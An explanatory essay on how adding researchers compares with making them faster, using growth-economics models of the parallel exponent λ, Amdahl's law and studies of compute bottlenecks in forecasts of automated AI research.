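# More researchers or faster ones: the returns to parallel research labour

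## What does it mean to trade researchers for speed?

The returns to parallel research labour are the gains in the pace of discovery from adding researchers who work at the same time. Growth economists describe them with a single exponent, λ, and commonly put it below 1, which means that doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the pace of discovery. A research effort can also grow if each researcher works faster, but longer hours and better tools speed up human researchers only a little. Greenblatt and Lifland remark in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* that AI companies cannot in effect pay more to get faster people. If software did the research, the effort could grow in both ways at once. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, consider it plausible that automated research will yield more numerous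 and more efficient AI systems, which would then automate more research. Forecasting such a process requires knowing how the two kinds of growth compare.

One example is the choice between 1,000 researchers working at ordinary speed and 100 working three times as fast. Each hour, the large group does 1,000 hours of ordinary research work and the small group does 300. The large group may still make less progress, because people working in parallel repeat each other's work and get in each other's way, and making researchers faster doesn't add to either problem.

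### The basic formula

The usual way to compare the two groups is a formula with two inputs:

rate of progress = c × s × N^λ

Here N is the number of researchers working at the same time, all of equal quality. Their serial speed, s, is how fast one researcher works through steps that must be done in order, relative to an ordinary human researcher, for whom s is 1. The constant c covers everything else that affects the rate of progress, such as the quality of the staff, their equipment and the state of the field. The parallel exponent, λ, is the percentage by which the rate of progress rises when N rises by 1% and speed and quality stay the same.

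If λ is 1, researchers lose nothing by working in parallel, and twice the staff makes twice the progress. If λ is 0, everyone after the first researcher adds nothing. In between, doubling the staff multiplies progress by 2^λ, so at λ = 0.5 it adds 41%. The formula gives the same 41% for going from 10 researchers to 20 as for going from 10,000 to 20,000, which is a strong assumption.

For the two groups above, the formula gives progress of c × 1,000^λ for the 1,000 ordinary researchers and c × 3 × 100^λ for the 100 fast ones. The large group's progress is therefore 10^λ ÷ 3 times the small group's, and the two are equal when λ is about 0.48. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), an attempt to model what happens once AI systems do all AI research, uses λ = 0.6. At that value, the ordinary researchers make about a third more progress. At λ = 0.4,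 the fast ones make about a fifth more, with less than a third of the working hours.

Speed has an exponent of 1 in the formula because a uniform speed-up only changes the unit of time. Suppose that everything in a laboratory runs at double speed, including the experiments, the computers and the delivery of parts as well as the researchers' thinking and talking. The same people then hold the same meetings, run the same redundant tests and reach the same results in the same order, but a year's worth of events takes six months. The rate of progress exactly doubles, however badly the researchers coordinate. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) makes the corresponding point about history: if every process accelerated uniformly, the same events would happen sooner and the course of history would not change. Adding researchers changes who works on what, so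 no argument of this kind can settle how much they add to progress.

The argument holds only if everything speeds up together, because s in the basic formula is the speed of the whole laboratory. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that speeding up some processes in effect slows down the rest. If a laboratory's researchers think ten times faster but its experiments take as long as before, it may make much less than ten times the progress.

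### The exchange rate

Multiplying the number of researchers by k multiplies the rate of progress by k^λ. Multiplying their speed by m multiplies it by m. The two changes are therefore equal when

m = k^λ, or, read the other way, k = m^(1/λ)

The exchange rate is the factor by which the number of researchers must increase to give the same rate of progress as a given speedup. In the formula, the exchange rate for that speedup depends only on λ, not on the constant c or the starting number of researchers.

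| λ | Effect of doubling the people on the rate of progress | Ten times the people is worth this multiple of speed | Doubling speed is worth this multiple of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | × 1.15 | 1.6 | 32 |
| 0.4 | × 1.32 | 2.5 | 5.7 |
| 0.55 | × 1.46 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 0.75 | × 1.68 | 5.6 | 2.5 |
| 1 | × 2 | 10 | 2 |

The last column changes most at low values of λ, where a small disagreement about λ can imply a large one about how many people a faster researcher could replace. A laboratory of 100 people could match a doubling of their speed by growing to about 250 people if λ = 0.75, about 570 if λ = 0.4 and 3,200 if λ = 0.2. The gap widens quickly for larger speed-ups because λ is in the denominator of the exponent. A tenfold speed-up is equivalent to having about 22 times as many people at λ = 0.75, about 320 times as many at λ = 0.4 and 100,000 times as many at λ = 0.2.

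The exponent λ is easy to confuse with the elasticity of substitution, which describes how the rate of exchange between two inputs changes as one of them becomes scarce. In the basic formula, one more researcher can make up for a loss of speed equal to λ × s ÷ N, so a higher λ means each added researcher makes up for a larger loss of speed. For any fixed λ, this rate is proportional to the ratio of speed to people, which is what an elasticity of substitution of 1 means. The elasticity is therefore 1 whether λ is 0.2 or 0.9.

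An elasticity of 1 is itself a substantial assumption, because it implies that enough researchers can make up for any loss of speed. At λ = 0.4, researchers working at a hundredth of the normal pace could keep up with a normal laboratory if there were 100,000 times as many of them. With an elasticity below 1, slow thinking would cap the rate of progress no matter how many researchers were hired. Forethought uses the value 1 for a different pair of inputs, researchers' thinking and the computing power for experiments, and flags that as an important assumption too.

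### Where the exponent comes from

The exponent λ predates the debate about AI. It is part of the idea production function, an equation that gives the rate of technological progress from research inputs and the current level of technology. In Paul Romer's 1990 growth model, the best known of the early versions, the growth rate of technology was proportional to the number of researchers. This means that λ was 1 and later discoveries were no harder than earlier ones, so doubling the number of researchers would permanently double the growth rate.

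The growth economist Charles Jones objected that nothing of the kind had happened. The number of scientists and engineers in research had risen exponentially, as Jones (1995) pointed out in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, while growth rates showed no trend. In a second article of the same year, Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, proposed a modified version of Romer's model that fits this record. Jones (2004), in *Growth and Ideas*, later set out the equation in the form that most authors now use. With the letters adapted to the ones above, it reads:

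g = θ × N^λ × A^(−β)

The growth rate of technology is g, its current level is A, and θ is a constant. The difficulty exponent, β, measures how quickly progress gets harder as technology advances. Each time A doubles, the growth rate that a given workforce can achieve falls by a factor of 2^β. If β = 0.25, the same researchers achieve a 16% lower growth rate after technology has doubled.

The equation differs from Romer's in two places, λ and β. The exponent λ allows for "stepping on toes", the loss when researchers who work at the same time duplicate or obstruct one another's work. Jones introduces λ as an elasticity and gives duplication as the reason to expect a value below 1, though the equation requires only that λ be positive. A value above 1 would mean that researchers help each other more than they get in each other's way. Stepping on toes alone cannot explain how growth stayed steady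 while the research workforce grew; the model also needs a positive β. With λ = 0.5 and β = 0, doubling the workforce would still raise the growth rate permanently, by 41% rather than the 100% in Romer's model.

Jones writes φ where the equation above has 1 − β, and φ is the net result of two opposing effects. Past discoveries give today's researchers better tools, which he calls standing on shoulders, but they also use up the obvious ideas. Because β is positive whenever φ is below 1, it can be positive even when the first effect is stronger. If the two effects cancel, so that φ = 0 and β = 1, each researcher produces as many new ideas as before, but each idea is a smaller fraction of the growing stock, so the growth rate falls unless the workforce keeps growing.

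Computer chips are the standard example. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that keeping chip density doubling every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Over roughly four decades, density doubled about 20 times while the research workforce doubled a little over four times.

The ratio between those two counts is called the returns to research, r, which is the number of times technology doubles when cumulative research input doubles. In the simplest model, r equals λ ÷ β. For g to stay constant while the workforce grows, N^λ and A^β must grow in proportion. If N doubles, N^λ rises by a factor of 2^λ, and A^β must do the same, which takes λ ÷ β doublings of A. When the workforce grows at a steady rate, cumulative research input doubles as often as the workforce does, so the same ratio applies to both.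 For chips, r is about 5.

Forecasters of AI progress watch whether r is above or below 1. If better software supplies the researchers, so that each doubling of A also doubles N, each doubling takes less time than the last if r is above 1 and more time if r is below 1. Because AI research also needs computing for experiments, Forethought multiplies λ by a labour share, α, which is the weight of researchers' thinking in producing software progress. Its median values are λ = 0.6, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, which give r = 0.6 × 0.5 ÷ 0.25 = 1.2.

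We can estimate r from a record of steady growth, but we learn very little about λ. The chip figures fit λ = 1 with β = 0.2 and λ = 0.5 with β = 0.1 equally well, yet doubling speed is equivalent to having 2 times as many researchers under the first pair and 4 times as many under the second. We therefore need some other kind of evidence to estimate the exchange rate.

### Speed as a separate input

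Jones's equation treats a larger workforce and a faster one the same way. In his full model, the research input is the number of researchers multiplied by the human capital (roughly, the skill and education) of each, and the exponent λ applies to the product. A researcher who gets twice as much done therefore counts as two researchers, including the loss from stepping on toes that a second person would bring. This matters little when all the scientists are human, since their speeds differ far less than their numbers can, but it matters a great deal for AI systems, which might run at many times human speed.

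The separation of researcher numbers from speed came with the debate over automated AI research. Forethought's general equation has a single quantity of cognitive labour, with one exponent on the whole, but its estimate of the first jump in progress after full automation splits that quantity in two. The scenario replaces each human researcher with 30 AI systems of equal ability, each thinking 30 times as fast. The larger number enters with the exponent λ × α = 0.3 and speeds up software progress 2.8 times. λ does not apply to the higher speed, which enters with the exponent α = 0.5 and speeds up progress 5.5 times. Together they give a gain of about 15 times. Had Forethought entered the same change in its general equation as 900 times the labour, the gain would have been about 7.7 times, so treating speed separately from numbers roughly doubles the estimate.

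Including the labour share, α, lowers the gains from both more researchers and faster ones, because experiments still need computing that has not grown. But it does not change the trade-off between them, so having 30 times as many researchers still gives the same gain as making them work 30^0.6, or 7.7, times as fast.

Greenblatt and Lifland go further and distinguish the number of workers, their quality and the serial time available to them. They compare an ordinary AI company with an imaginary one that has 50 times the staff, all of them world-class, and 50 times the serial time. For a workforce that grows from 4,000 to 200,000, they suggest a "parallelization exponent" (their term for λ) of 0.3. At that value, the fifty-fold increase in staff raises speed only about threefold.

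## Why does doubling the researchers not double the progress?

A car maker that doubles its workers, machines and materials can make twice as many cars, because it can run a second copy of the same factory. A second research team could likewise repeat the first team's research, but Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that the second set of results would be worth almost nothing. Economists call cars rival goods, because one person's use of a car gets in the way of another's, and they call ideas nonrival. Once someone has designed a better engine, every factory can use the design, so extra researchers speed up progress only if they find something different to do.

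### Duplication

Suppose that a field has M equally good questions and that each of N researchers picks one at random, without knowing what the others have picked. One researcher misses a particular question with probability 1 − 1/M, so all of them miss it with probability (1 − 1/M)^N. The expected number of different questions under study is then

M × (1 − (1 − 1/M)^N)

With 1,000 questions, 100 researchers cover about 95 and 200 cover about 181, so doubling the workforce adds 90%. But 1,000 researchers cover about 632 and 2,000 cover about 865, so doubling adds only 37%. A single researcher working 1,000 times as fast would answer all 1,000 questions in the same time, because people remember which questions they have already answered.

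Real researchers know something about each other's plans, which reduces the overlap. But some questions are better than others, and everyone can see which ones look promising. If all 1,000 researchers choose among the same 100 questions, at least 900 of them repeat someone else's work.

Better communication would not prevent all duplicated research, because some of it is deliberate. Jones and Williams (1999), in *Too Much of a Good Thing?*, distinguish accidental duplication, as when two researchers independently find the same improvement in inkjet printing, from patent races, in which several firms knowingly pursue the same computer chip because the winner gets the profits. Competition for credit can also cause accidental duplication. According to *MACC* (2026), a paper on organising scientific work among AI agents, scientists who hope to be first withhold their results, and others then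 test the same hypotheses again.

### Steps that must follow one another

Even researchers who never repeat each other's work may have to wait for each other's results. Trammell's example is doubling the productivity of a robot factory. Engineers have to find possible improvements, put them in place and test them, probably over several rounds, and no number of engineers with today's tools could finish in ten minutes. A project can't take less time than its critical path, which is the longest chain of steps that people must do one after another.

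Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967 for computers with several processors, turns this into a formula. Let p be the share of the work that people can divide among themselves. If the whole job takes one researcher one year, the indivisible part takes 1 − p years whatever the size of the team, and N researchers finish the rest in p/N years. Hence

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/N)

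If 90% of the work is divisible, 10 researchers finish 5.3 times as fast as one, 100 researchers 9.2 times as fast, and 1,000 researchers 9.9 times as fast. No team can reach 10 times. Going from 100 researchers to 200 makes the team about 4% faster. Doubling everyone's speed halves the time for the indivisible part too, as long as that part consists of thinking rather than waiting for experiments.

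The law applies to a job of fixed size. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026), which models how much human effort AI-assisted work requires, compares it with the computer scientist John Gustafson's 1988 reply that people with more processors can take on more work in the same time. A university that doubles its staff can likewise start twice as many projects, even if none of them finishes sooner. The critical path therefore limits how soon a particular result arrives more than it limits how many results arrive in a year. This does not hold in a field where each project builds on the last, because the field as a whole then has a critical path.

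The divisible share can also grow as people come to understand a problem. Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, call the ease of dividing a problem its "surface area" and use the atomic bomb as their example. By 1942 physicists had broken the task into sub-problems that separate groups could work on, such as isotope separation and metallurgy, which nobody could have listed in 1932. Levin and Maas judge that even 40% of American GDP, a hundred times the Manhattan Project's peak share, would probably not have produced a bomb by 1935. Nobody can test that judgement, but it explains why a large workforce may achieve little in a young field and a great deal in the same field ten years later.

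### Keeping up with each other

Dividing the work also creates extra work, because people have to fit their results together. A group of N people contains N(N − 1)/2 pairs, which is 45 for 10 people, 4,950 for 100 and 499,500 for 1,000. The software engineer Fred Brooks drew on this count in his warning about adding people to late projects.

Suppose that keeping up with one colleague takes 0.5% of a person's working time and that everyone has to keep up with everyone else. In a group of 50, each person loses about a quarter of their time, so the group does as much work as about 38 people who don't need to communicate. A group of 100 loses half its time and does the work of about 50. Beyond that size, each additional person reduces the total, and at about 200 people communication takes up everyone's time.

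Organisations can limit the communication that extra researchers require by not having everyone talk to everyone. A group of 100 people contains 4,950 pairs. If they form ten teams of ten and one member of each team speaks for it, there are 450 pairs within the teams and 45 between the speakers, a tenth of the original number, though speakers pass on less than they hear. Splitting the work into modules reduces communication further. The people who build a telescope's camera can ignore most decisions about its mount once both groups have agreed how the two parts will join. But somebody has to understand the problem well enough to divide it in the right place, and in a young field perhaps nobody does.

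Scientists have to read each other's work even if they never meet. *Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities* (Nunn, Horner and colleagues, 2026) models knowledge as a ladder that every researcher climbs. Researchers take turns at random, each on average once per unit of time. Anyone on the highest occupied rung uses the turn to climb to a new one, and anyone lower down uses it to catch up. After each advance only one person is on the top rung, so most of the next turns go to people who are catching up. With 10,000 researchers, the next advance takes about 125 turns.

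The community advances at about √(2N/π) rungs per unit of time, which is 8 for 100 researchers and 80 for 10,000. In the basic formula, this means λ is 0.5. Nunn and colleagues assume in this version that researchers always know who is ahead. In a second version, researchers don't know, so they copy others at random and spend a fixed share of their turns on new work. If that share is half, a community of two advances 0.72 rungs per unit of time, and no community, however large, exceeds about 1.36.

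Both versions probably exaggerate the loss for science as a whole, because they assume that all knowledge forms a single sequence in which each step builds on the last. A chemist who studies batteries doesn't have to catch up with one who studies proteins. The assumption is more reasonable within a narrow speciality.

### Searching for the best approach, or for any that works

Much research consists of trying many candidates, such as crop varieties or manufacturing methods, without knowing which is best. If their quality follows a bell curve, the best of 10 is on average 1.5 standard deviations better than a typical candidate, the best of 100 is 2.5 better, and the best of 1,000 is 3.2 better. Each tenfold increase in effort therefore gains less than the one before.

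*Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (Kortum, 1997) bases a model of economic growth on this kind of search. Researchers draw production techniques at random from a fixed distribution, and a new technique matters only if it beats every earlier one. The working-paper version, *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (Kortum, 1994), gives the derivation. After I draws, each draw is equally likely to be the best, so the latest one sets a record with probability 1/I. The expected number of records is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/I, or about 5.2 after 100 draws and only 9.8 after 10,000.

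Kortum then assumes a Pareto distribution, which has a long tail of very good techniques. With this distribution, each record improves on the last by the same percentage on average, and productivity rises as a fixed power of the total number of draws. He reports that statistical estimates of that power are generally below 0.1. At 0.1, doubling the total research ever done would raise productivity by about 7%.

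This argument is about the difficulty exponent, β, and doesn't imply a low λ. The probability 1/I that a new draw sets a record depends on how many draws people have made so far, not on whether they made them at the same time. A hundred researchers who make one draw each therefore do as well as one researcher who works a hundred times as fast and makes a hundred draws. In Kortum's model, the rate at which records arrive is proportional to current research divided by the stock of past research. For a given stock, twice as many researchers set records twice as fast, so λ is 1.

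Doubling the researchers can halve the average wait for a first success. Suppose that any approach above a fixed standard will do, and that a lone researcher trying approaches at random needs 100 years on average to find one. A hundred researchers searching independently have a hundred times the chance of success each month, so the average wait falls to one year. The gain is proportional because the standard stays fixed and each new try is as likely to succeed as the last. In Kortum's model, each success raises the standard for the next one, so tries become less and less likely to succeed.

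The proportional gain also requires that each try is short and that researchers learn nothing from failures. If a try takes two years, no number of researchers can succeed in less than two years. If researchers do learn from failures, tries in sequence are worth more than tries in parallel. Someone guessing a number between 1 and 1,000 who is told "too high" or "too low" after each guess needs at most ten guesses. Ten people who each guess once at the same time can do little more than narrow the range to about 90 numbers.

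Searchers can also escape the diminishing returns if they get a better set of candidates. Kortum started from the model in Evenson and Kislev's *Stochastic Model of Applied Research* (1976), in which applied researchers search a given distribution of candidates and basic research shifts that distribution. Adding applied researchers then helps much more if others are working on the underlying science.

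### Less able recruits

A growing profession may also have to hire people who are less good at the job. Suppose that 100 able researchers each do one unit of work a year and that the next 100 recruits do half a unit each. Doubling the workforce then raises total output by only half, from 100 to 150. The true λ is 1, because nobody has duplicated or obstructed anyone else's work, but someone who counted only heads would infer that it is about 0.58. The loss would be the same if the recruits worked alone or after the first group had retired. It would disappear if the recruits were as able as their colleagues, as copies of a single AI system would be.

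Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, estimate that the average ability of American researchers fell by 49% between 1960 and 2017, while their share of the workforce tripled. They infer ability from earnings. People who left research earned less than those who stayed, which suggests that people close to entering or leaving the profession are less able than its average member. Most of the fall comes from the expansion of college education, since the share of graduates who do research went down. The estimate depends on how closely pay tracks talent for research, which is uncertain. Ekerdt and Wu also cite a Danish study that found that the average IQ of new doctoral students dropped substantially after Denmark expanded its PhD programmes.

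*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* takes Ekerdt and Wu's work to mean that falling researcher ability accounts for about half of the apparent stepping-on-toes effect. But their equation has no such effect, because it makes new ideas proportional to the total ability of all researchers, which amounts to setting λ at 1. Their correction lowers β instead, by nearly half. They describe the decline in ability as transitional, since it should stop once the share of people in research stops growing. The correction probably also affects estimates of λ, but their paper doesn't show by how much.

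### When researchers help each other

Extra researchers can also make their colleagues more productive, in which case λ could exceed 1.

Specialisation is the simplest way for doubling the researchers to more than double the progress. Suppose that a line of research requires ten skills, each of which takes a year to learn. Over a forty-year career, a lone researcher spends ten years learning and thirty working. Ten specialists spend one year each on learning and have 390 years of work between them, so ten times the people do thirteen times the work. The advantage stops growing once the group has a specialist for every skill, so going from ten people to twenty only doubles the output.

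Shared tools have a similar effect. Suppose a program takes one researcher a year to write and saves each user a week a year. It saves as much time as it took to write in about five years if ten people use it, and in less than three weeks if 1,000 do. Again, because ideas are nonrival, everybody can use the same program and a second copy adds nothing, so more tools are worth writing in a larger field.

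*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) describes how sharing methods, software libraries and findings reduces the work that later advances require, though it allows that comparable advances may still take more and more work over time. Savings for later researchers belong to what Jones calls standing on shoulders, which is part of β. Only help from colleagues working at the same time raises λ.

A more ambitious argument is that any two people's ideas might combine into a third, so the number of possible combinations, and perhaps progress too, grows roughly with the square of N. Jones reports that the economist George Akerlof wondered how many such combinations were like chicken ice cream. Researchers also have to examine the combinations, and their total time grows only in proportion to N. A field that can't tell the good combinations from the bad in advance will therefore leave most of them untried.

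Variety of approach is a better reason to expect large gains from adding researchers, at least in small groups. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. People who think alike miss the same things, so a hundredth Einstein would add little. If a problem requires two insights and one person is unlikely to have both, two researchers who think differently may solve it when one alone might get nowhere.

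A colleague with a different job can also catch mistakes. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) compares three ways of using language models to do economic theory. A single worker reached a deep result fastest but had no independent check on it. In a pair with one prover and one checker, the checker caught three false claims. This was a single exercise, so it doesn't measure λ, but it shows that going over the same work twice is not always wasteful.

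These gains should outweigh the drawbacks of adding researchers in groups that still lack a necessary skill or viewpoint, or are too small to justify building their own tools. They should matter less once a group has the skills, viewpoints and tools it needs, because another researcher is then more likely to resemble someone already there, while duplicated work and time spent communicating keep increasing. A single goal, secrecy between rivals and long chains of dependent steps all make groups reach that point at a smaller size.

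A large field can postpone diminishing returns by finding new questions as it grows. In the duplication model, 2,000 researchers with 2,000 questions cover twice as many as 1,000 researchers with 1,000 questions, so the returns stay proportional. Trammell's *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* describes a growth model of this kind by the economist Alwyn Young. In Young's model, extra researchers do very little to improve any one product, and a larger research workforce is productive only if the range of products widens. Doubling the staff should therefore do more for a university that can open new departments than for a company trying to improve one product.

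## What is faster thinking worth when experiments take as long as before?

In the basic formula, speed counts in full only if the whole laboratory speeds up, and automated research would speed up only part of it. An AI system that reasons 30 times as fast as a person still has to wait for a crop to ripen or a long calculation to finish.

### Waiting for results

Suppose that a project spends a share w of its time waiting for experiments and the rest on thinking, which here includes reading, discussion and writing code. If thinking becomes s times as fast and the experiments take as long as before, the project takes w + (1 − w)/s of its original time. Hence

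speed-up = 1 ÷ (w + (1 − w)/s)

This is Amdahl's law again, with waiting in place of the indivisible work. In a 100-day project with 20 days of waiting, w is 0.2. If thinking becomes 30 times as fast, the other 80 days shrink to less than three, but the waiting still takes 20, so the project goes only 4.4 times as fast. Even infinitely fast thinkers would finish it only 5 times as fast. If waiting makes up half of the original project time, thinking 30 times as fast makes the project go only 1.9 times as fast.

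At λ = 0.6, matching a laboratory in which everything runs 30 times as fast takes about 290 times as many researchers. Matching one that is 4.4 times as fast takes only about 12 times as many, provided they have the equipment they need.

Fast researchers can recover some of the lost speed by reorganising their work. Suppose the 20 days of waiting consist of ten two-day experiments, run one after another. If the researchers run them in two batches of five, the waiting falls to four days and the project goes 15 times as fast as it originally did. If they instead make each experiment half as long, or choose so well that they need only five of the ten, it goes about 8 times as fast. But batching requires five times as much equipment at once, and people who must choose five experiments before seeing any results will probably include some that earlier results would have made unnecessary.

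How much researchers could recover in practice is a matter of opinion. In interviews for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), five current or former researchers at leading AI companies imagined having 30 copies of every employee, each thinking 30 times as fast. Most named the running time of experiments as the main limit, but they disagreed about how much time better thinking could save. One expected smaller experiments, used wherever possible, to speed up experimental work by 5%, and another expected a tenfold gain. Estimates of the gain from eliminating bugs ranged from 5% to fivefold.

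Small experiments should gain the most from faster thinking, because writing the code often takes longer than running it. But their results may not hold for larger models. One interviewee pointed out that training on human feedback works with OpenAI's language models GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved the much smaller GPT-1 or GPT-2. A team that had tested the method only on small models could have abandoned it.

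### How long an experiment takes, and how many can run

How long an experiment takes and how many experiments the available computers can run at once are separate limits, though people often call both "the compute bottleneck". Suppose each experiment takes two days and a laboratory's computers can run ten at a time, which gives five results a day. If the researchers devise two experiments a day, some of the computers stand idle. If they think 30 times as fast, they could devise 60 a day, but they would still get only five results a day. Ten times as many computers would raise the total to 50 a day, but each result would still arrive two days after its experiment began.

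A shortage of computers holds back a large workforce as much as a fast one, since 30 times as many ordinary researchers would also devise 60 experiments a day. Long experiments mainly hold back the fast workforce. A thousand people can wait for a thousand different experiments at the same time, but one person working a thousand times as fast may need the result of one experiment before choosing the next.

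Some laboratories can finish an experiment sooner by running it on more computers. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), which supports the authors' AI 2027 scenario of rapid AI development, describes a company whose most important team uses 20% of the computing. Giving that team all of the computing today might make it only 1.5 times as fast, because the computers would be mostly idle while people wrote the next piece of code. If AI systems wrote the code almost instantly, the team might work about 5 times as fast with all of the computing. Plant breeders cannot shorten their experiments this way, because a crop needs its growing season however many fields are available.

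### Where λ goes in the formula

Let E be the amount of computing available for experiments, and let s now mean the speed of thinking alone. One version of the formula, which applies λ only to the number of researchers, is

rate of progress = c × (s × N^λ)^α × E^(1−α)

The labour share, α, now has a counterpart, 1 − α, which is the weight of computing. At Forethought's value of 0.5 for α, doubling the computing adds 41% to the rate of progress. Another version applies λ to the whole research input:

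rate of progress = c × ((s × N)^α × E^(1−α))^λ

The two versions agree about the effect of adding researchers and disagree about everything else. With α = 0.5 and λ = 0.6, they give these results:

| Change | λ on the number of researchers only | λ on the whole research input |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as many researchers | × 1.23 | × 1.23 |
| Thinking twice as fast | × 1.41 | × 1.23 |
| Twice the computing | × 1.41 | × 1.23 |
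| Thinking and computers both twice as fast | × 2 | × 1.52 |
| Twice the researchers and twice the computing | × 1.74 | × 1.52 |

Only the version with λ on the number of researchers distinguishes more researchers from faster ones. With λ on the whole input, doubling speed has the same effect as doubling the workforce, whatever the value of λ. Running both thinking and computers twice as fast must also double progress, but in this second version progress rises by only 52%.

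In one paper, Forethought nevertheless applies λ to the whole input in its simulations but only to the number of researchers in its estimate of the first jump in progress. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, also apply λ to the whole input, as does *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which leaves computing for experiments out of its model.

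Forethought's choice has a reasonable defence. Its simulations count an improvement in AI systems' thinking speed as the number of extra copies that would have helped equally, so they convert speed to numbers before applying λ. As long as computing stays fixed, the simulations then give the same answer with either version. But a reader can't work out the exchange rate from such a model, because the rate is one of the model's inputs.

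### Can thinking replace computing?

Both versions set the elasticity of substitution between thinking and computing at 1, so a shortage of computing never caps the rate of progress. One illustration in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses the equivalent of an elasticity of about 0.83. At that value, with computing fixed, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress by at most about 30 times.

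Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity, which is the percentage by which computing per employee rises when pay rises by 1% relative to the price of computing. They used data on four AI companies, OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, from 2014 to 2024, and assumed that each company chooses the cheapest mix of staff and computing for the research it wants to do. Over those years computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. Computing per employee should therefore have risen a lot if the companies could easily use computing in place of people, and hardly at all if they needed the two in fixed proportions.

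Whitfill and Wu use 27 yearly observations to estimate an elasticity of 2.58, which would make computing and thinking good substitutes for each other. But progress may depend on how many experiments a company can run on models of nearly the largest size, and each of these takes more computing as AI models grow. When they use the number of these near-frontier experiments as their measure instead, the estimate falls to −0.10. Their model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, more thinking without more near-frontier experiments would bring no extra progress.

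The opposite results come from the same spending record, in which the companies devoted a growing share of their research budgets to computing. Because the price of a unit of computing was falling, they appear to have switched to the cheaper input, as buyers do when one input can replace another. But the price of a near-frontier experiment was rising, so by that measure they spent more on an input as it became more expensive, as buyers do when they can't manage without it.

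Neither estimate is secure. The companies don't publish how much computing goes to research, so Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant by assumption, and they warn that the estimate near zero could be badly wrong if the ratio changed. The higher estimate changed completely when they added the size of training runs to the regression, which shouldn't have happened if computing as such were the right measure. It also fell to 0.89, slightly below the dividing line of 1, when they calculated computing prices differently.

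Better pay data probably wouldn't settle the matter, because the disagreement is about what research consumes. Using only DeepMind, which has the best pay data, Whitfill and Wu get 2.30 and −0.01. Because changes in research productivity might affect both pay and the use of computing, they also repeated the analysis with local wage levels in place of the companies' own pay decisions, and got 2.77 and 0.13. The study also treats all staff as identical. It bears on whether more people can replace computing, but its data include no researchers who thought 30 times as fast.

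Even if the elasticity is near zero, faster thinkers could still speed up progress by learning more from small experiments. If researchers can predict the behaviour of a full-sized model from a test at a thousandth of the size, the same computers can run a thousand times as many useful experiments. Whitfill and Wu hold this skill fixed, but better researchers might improve it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists it among the possible ways round a shortage of computing, along with methods that need less computing and advances that need no experiments. But the same paper notes that small tests would have understated the value of the transformer, the design behind most current language models, because its gains are large when there is a lot of computing for training and fairly small when there is little.

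The question remains open. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) still treats computing for experiments as a possible bottleneck, depending on how strongly it complements AI capabilities. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes assigning computing budgets at random, so that researchers wouldn't have to infer the answer from companies' spending.

### What researchers expect from a tenth of the computing

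Kokotajlo and Lifland informally polled six AI safety researchers on Slack about how much they would slow down with less computing. The median answer was 60% of their current speed, and the answers ranged from 20% to 100%. Forethought describes this poll as interviews in which AI researchers expected 40% slower progress with a tenth of the computing. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought research on the most advanced models depends more heavily on computing, so they lowered the figure to 40% of current speed, which is 60% slower.

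They use the figure to estimate the value of faster thinking. Making researchers think 30 times as fast with the same computers is equivalent to making the whole laboratory 30 times as fast and then cutting its computing to a thirtieth. They estimate that a laboratory with a thirtieth of the computing would progress at 22% of the normal rate, and 30 × 0.22 gives a speed-up of about 7. This is half the roughly 14 they would have got by extrapolating from the poll's own median, because they adjusted for how they judged the six people polled to differ from colleagues at the frontier.

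The poll also asks about computing capacity, which leaves out most of the effect of how long experiments take. A researcher with a tenth of the computers can still start a small experiment in the evening and read the result in the morning, but for someone who thinks 30 times as fast, that night is as long as a month. So 7 may be too high for research in which each experiment depends on the last. On the other hand, it may be too low, because people asked to imagine losing nine tenths of their computing may picture their present projects with fewer machines, and they would find better ways of working if the shortage lasted.

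Respondents to the poll also estimated the effect of having ten times as much computing, and their median answer was a gain of only 18%. If computing had a constant share, a loss of 40% from a tenth of the computing would imply a gain of 67% from ten times as much. An elasticity below 1 would produce a smaller gain, because people with plenty of computing run short of time to use it. But in a separate Twitter poll with 185 responses, the median gain was between 20% and 100%, towards the upper end, which is compatible with a constant share, though none of these numbers is strong evidence.

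### Reading an estimate of λ

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that having 30 times as many researchers, on top of the higher speed, would multiply progress by another 3. Since 30^0.32 is about 3 and computing power is unchanged, 0.32 is an estimate of λ × α, not of λ alone. Their sevenfold gain from speed implies that α is about 0.57, so λ is about 0.32 / 0.57, or 0.56. By their figures, then, doubling thinking speed is equivalent to having about three and a half times as many researchers. Treating 0.32 as λ would wrongly raise that to almost nine times.

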